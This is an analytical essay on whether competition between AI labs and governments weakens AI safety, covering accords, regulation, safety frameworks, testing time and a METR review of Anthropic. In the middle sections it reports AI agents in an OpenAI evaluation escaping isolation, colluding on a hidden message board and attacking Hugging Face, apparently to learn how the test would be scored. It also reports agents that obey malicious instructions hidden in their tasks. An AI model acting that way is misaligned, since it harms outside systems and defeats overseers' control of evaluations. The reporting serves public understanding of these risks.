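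The industry wrote much of the text. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea after a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then circulated a draft. It set no penalties or timetable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it, but neither company signed.

The timetable came on 3 December, after the six signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) met the government's AI task force.

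| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Put basic internal rules for those safeguards into force | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

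A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the audit has not started. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the labs' pledges to hire auditors are still voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish.

The accord followed the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, so a government that wants dominance in AI can still respond to accidents. But the government chose a response that does little to slow development. All six companies accept the same duties, so none is put at a disadvantage to the others, and the accord doesn't require any of them to delay a model. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

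### China, Britain and the European Union

China has kept its main controls on AI throughout the race. Since August 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots and similar services with regulators, who pay particular attention to political content. In September 2025 the government began to require labels on AI-generated material. Official guidance published that month discusses the loss of human control over AI but is not binding. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. Competition with the United States may be the reason, but officials have not publicly said so.

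The delay to Britain's planned AI bill is better evidence of competitive pressure than two decisions the government made in February 2025. The Guardian reported that month that ministers were reluctant to make the country less attractive to AI companies. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI, but the British government complained that the text did too little about national security, whereas Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute dropped work on bias but continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, so the change hardly affected safety as defined here.

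The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI in the same week as Vance's speech. Its official reason was that member states and parliament were unlikely to agree. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure had prompted the wider move to lighter rules. She said the aim was to make Europe more competitive, which is still a form of rivalry. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

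The duties of companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. This is roughly the closest comparison with a government under less competitive pressure. Europe has few frontier developers to protect and has kept binding rules for them, while the United States has many and relies on voluntary pledges. But the difference may not be due to the AI race, since the EU also regulates chemicals and food more strictly than the United States does.

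As another rough comparison, the table shows the early budgets of three safety institutes alongside a large sum that each institute's government assigned to AI capacity at about the same time.

| Country | Safety institute | AI capacity | Safety as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 budget, over five years | C$50 million | C$2 billion for compute | 2.5% |
| United States, 2024 | Up to $10 million | $5.9 billion in AI obligations | 0.2% |
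| Britain, 2023 | £100 million | £900 million for public computers | 11% |

The shares are low partly because testing a model costs much less than building the computer that trains it. The American capacity figure also includes research grants, some of which pay for safety work. A share can also change when safety work does not. Britain's share rose when it shelved its largest planned computer in 2024 and fell when it revived the project in 2025, but the institute's work did not change. Detecting an effect of rivalry would require figures for more than one year, to show whether safety budgets fell, or grew more slowly than expected, when a rival advanced.

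### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies have been more explicit than governments about what they would do if a rival took more risk. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they will use as their models become more capable. The leading frameworks allow a company to depart from its commitments if competitors behave differently.

| Framework | When the developer may do less |
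|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | If another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | If other developers do not adopt similar protections |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
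| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general commitment to pause alone |

Before OpenAI lowers a requirement under its clause, it must confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the decision, and judge that doing so will not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning behind such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if a rival has already released an equally dangerous system. But two companies with the same clause can each use the other's release as a reason to lower their requirements, and each company judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

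Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy drew the most attention. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version tied defined levels of model capability to safeguards and required the company to pause training if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The third version separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself.

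Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that cites both "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Many critics concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some now consider safety commitments from AI companies worthless, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

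This is among the clearest statements by a developer that competition led it to weaken a safety rule, but it is weaker evidence that the company became less safe. Anthropic had not paused training under the old rule, so nobody knows whether it would have done so if pausing had required a large sacrifice. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also added sections on regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

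Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation. The pause shows that a company can hold back despite competition. But Anthropic had released a leading model three weeks earlier, which made the pause less of a sacrifice, and pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally.

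### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some employees and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models. It had once allowed months, and one person who tested GPT-4, an earlier model, had six. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

The report offers a rare comparison of one company before and after competition increased. Testers were already examining GPT-4 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and rivals rushed to respond. But the later models also differed from GPT-4 in other ways, and the sources were anonymous. Automated tests can cover more in a day than people can, so a fall in testing time from months to days does not mean that testers found proportionately fewer problems. It would be stronger evidence that safety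 suffered if testers had more often discovered serious flaws after release.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, the outside evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation would be scored.

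Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees had warned OpenAI's executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further protections. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, read this as a simple case of racing in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), subtitled "They raced ahead, anyway".

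Companies without close rivals also have deadlines, because customers and investors expect new products, so a release date is not proof of racing. But a Chinese account of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), reports that Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, linked OpenAI's security to competition. He said it was what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about protecting its systems. Saxe was judging from outside OpenAI, and a company spokesman replied that it took every safety concern seriously, but accepted that it had to improve faster.

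Some of OpenAI's problems are older than the present race. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes internal concerns about security practices from before ChatGPT, when OpenAI already had competitors but far less money was at stake. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked outside systems. This could be because the whole industry is rushing, or because nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably.

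On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state can prove this without showing that competition was the reason the safeguards were inadequate. The case could still provide evidence about the role of competition if it reveals internal messages about why OpenAI chose its schedule.

OpenAI slowed down after the accident, but only briefly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) that the company paused training of its most advanced model and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

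### What METR saw and could not publish

The effect of rivalry on openness is easier to establish. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

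METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out:

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
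| Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR did not estimate how much of the acceleration, if any, came from rivalry. But faster progress may intensify the rivalry, because at double the pace a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before.

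Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material "could accelerate other AI developers". A company without competitors would have had no such reason, so this is direct evidence that rivalry reduced what readers can check. Anthropic's stated motive also fits its action closely, unlike the motive stated for the American repeal.

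Anthropic's secrecy may also benefit safety. If the missing pages describe ways to speed up AI research, publishing them could make every laboratory faster. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding information that merely helps it make money, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company was less certain and called a doubling plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied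 a 1.97-fold speed-up.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Officials could get the missing evidence by reading the full report in confidence, which would let them judge the danger without giving Anthropic's methods to its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A smaller step would be for every leading developer to accept a similar review, because the most open company now faces questions that its rivals avoid.

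### Two accidents in the space race

Investigators have had decades to study the role of haste in the space race. On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died when fire swept through their Apollo 1 capsule during a launch rehearsal. On 24 April that year, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz 1 capsule hit the ground after its parachutes failed.

NASA's review board found that the Apollo 1 cabin contained pressurised pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and that the crew could not open the hatch quickly. It also found that the contractor had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, which suggests a rush. But the board mainly criticised the Apollo team for paying too little attention to ordinary questions of crew safety. A Senate committee blamed overconfidence after years of successful tests with pure oxygen. The clearest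 statement about the schedule came from the flight director Gene Kranz, who recalled in his memoir telling his staff that they were "too gung ho about the schedule".

The evidence of haste is stronger for Soyuz 1. All three earlier attempts to launch a Soyuz without a crew had failed seriously. The Soviet Union had not put anyone in orbit for two years, during which American astronauts had flown ten Gemini missions, and Soviet leaders wanted a success. The official commission traced Komarov's death to a main parachute that stuck in its container. Historians working from memoirs and archives later emphasised the political pressure to fly. An investigation into an AI accident could likewise identify the technical fault correctly but leave out why managers accepted the risk.

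Both countries then stopped flying crews, the United States for about 20 months and the Soviet Union for 18. NASA stopped first, before it could know that its rival would soon have to do the same, and the time it spent on safety did not keep it from reaching the Moon first. The comparison with AI is limited because each country was risking its own crew. Managers have less reason to stop when others share the risk, and after a large AI disaster they might not have the chance.

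### Agreements between rivals

Rivals have also agreed on some limits. In May 2024, 16 companies, among them the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement required little of either side, since neither wanted to hand over such decisions, but it shows that the two countries can still reach some agreements on AI while competing.

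The most recent example is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that it lacked means of enforcement.

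The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call in Paris. Without the two governments most often said to be racing, it cannot reassure either of them about the other. But competition does not fully explain who joined. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, while Microsoft had refused that accord but signed in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete as hard as anyone, signed both. Companies evidently accept promises more readily when they remain free to set their own pace.

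Shared alerts could still be useful. If one company discovers that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, it can warn others so that they fix the fault before it causes an accident. Companies may also find it easier to agree on alerts than on limits on speed, because a company can describe a failure without revealing how it trains its models.

### Whether it is safer to be ahead

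Many people who worry about AI risk still want their own side to stay ahead. They reason that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful developer does more good by leading than by staying out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, states the premise behind this reasoning, which is that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. On this view, falling behind is dangerous if the winner is less careful.

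Whether the argument works depends on how much caution a developer gives up to stay ahead and on how its rival responds. As an invented example, suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and a careless rival has a 30% chance if it wins.

| | Careful developer's chance of winning | Its risk if it wins | Rival's risk if it wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
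| Neither hurries | 40% | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| The careful one hurries a little | 60% | 15% | 30% | 21% |
| The careful one hurries a lot | 60% | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| Both hurry | 40% | 15% | 40% | 30% |

Hurrying raises the careful developer's own risk, so it helps here only if that risk stays below about 17% and the rival doesn't speed up in response. Someone who expects the rival to go at full speed regardless has good reason to accept the argument for hurrying, but someone who thinks the rival is reacting to them should reject it, because their own haste would make both developers more dangerous.

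The United States and China each present the other as a reason to compete. American officials warn about an authoritarian China, and Chinese officials have reason to distrust a country that openly seeks dominance and withholds advanced chips. Distrust of rivals has also led people to start new AI companies. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and they helped to found OpenAI. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023, also in the name of safety. These founders may have been sincere, but their companies added to the competition.

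The United States and China each claim to be more careful than the other, and at most one of them can be right. In September 2025 the American government's AI testing centre reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. That is a real difference in safeguards, but an agency of one of the competitors measured it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, however, were American. Tests by evaluators that both countries trust would give a better answer, but neither government has agreed to any.
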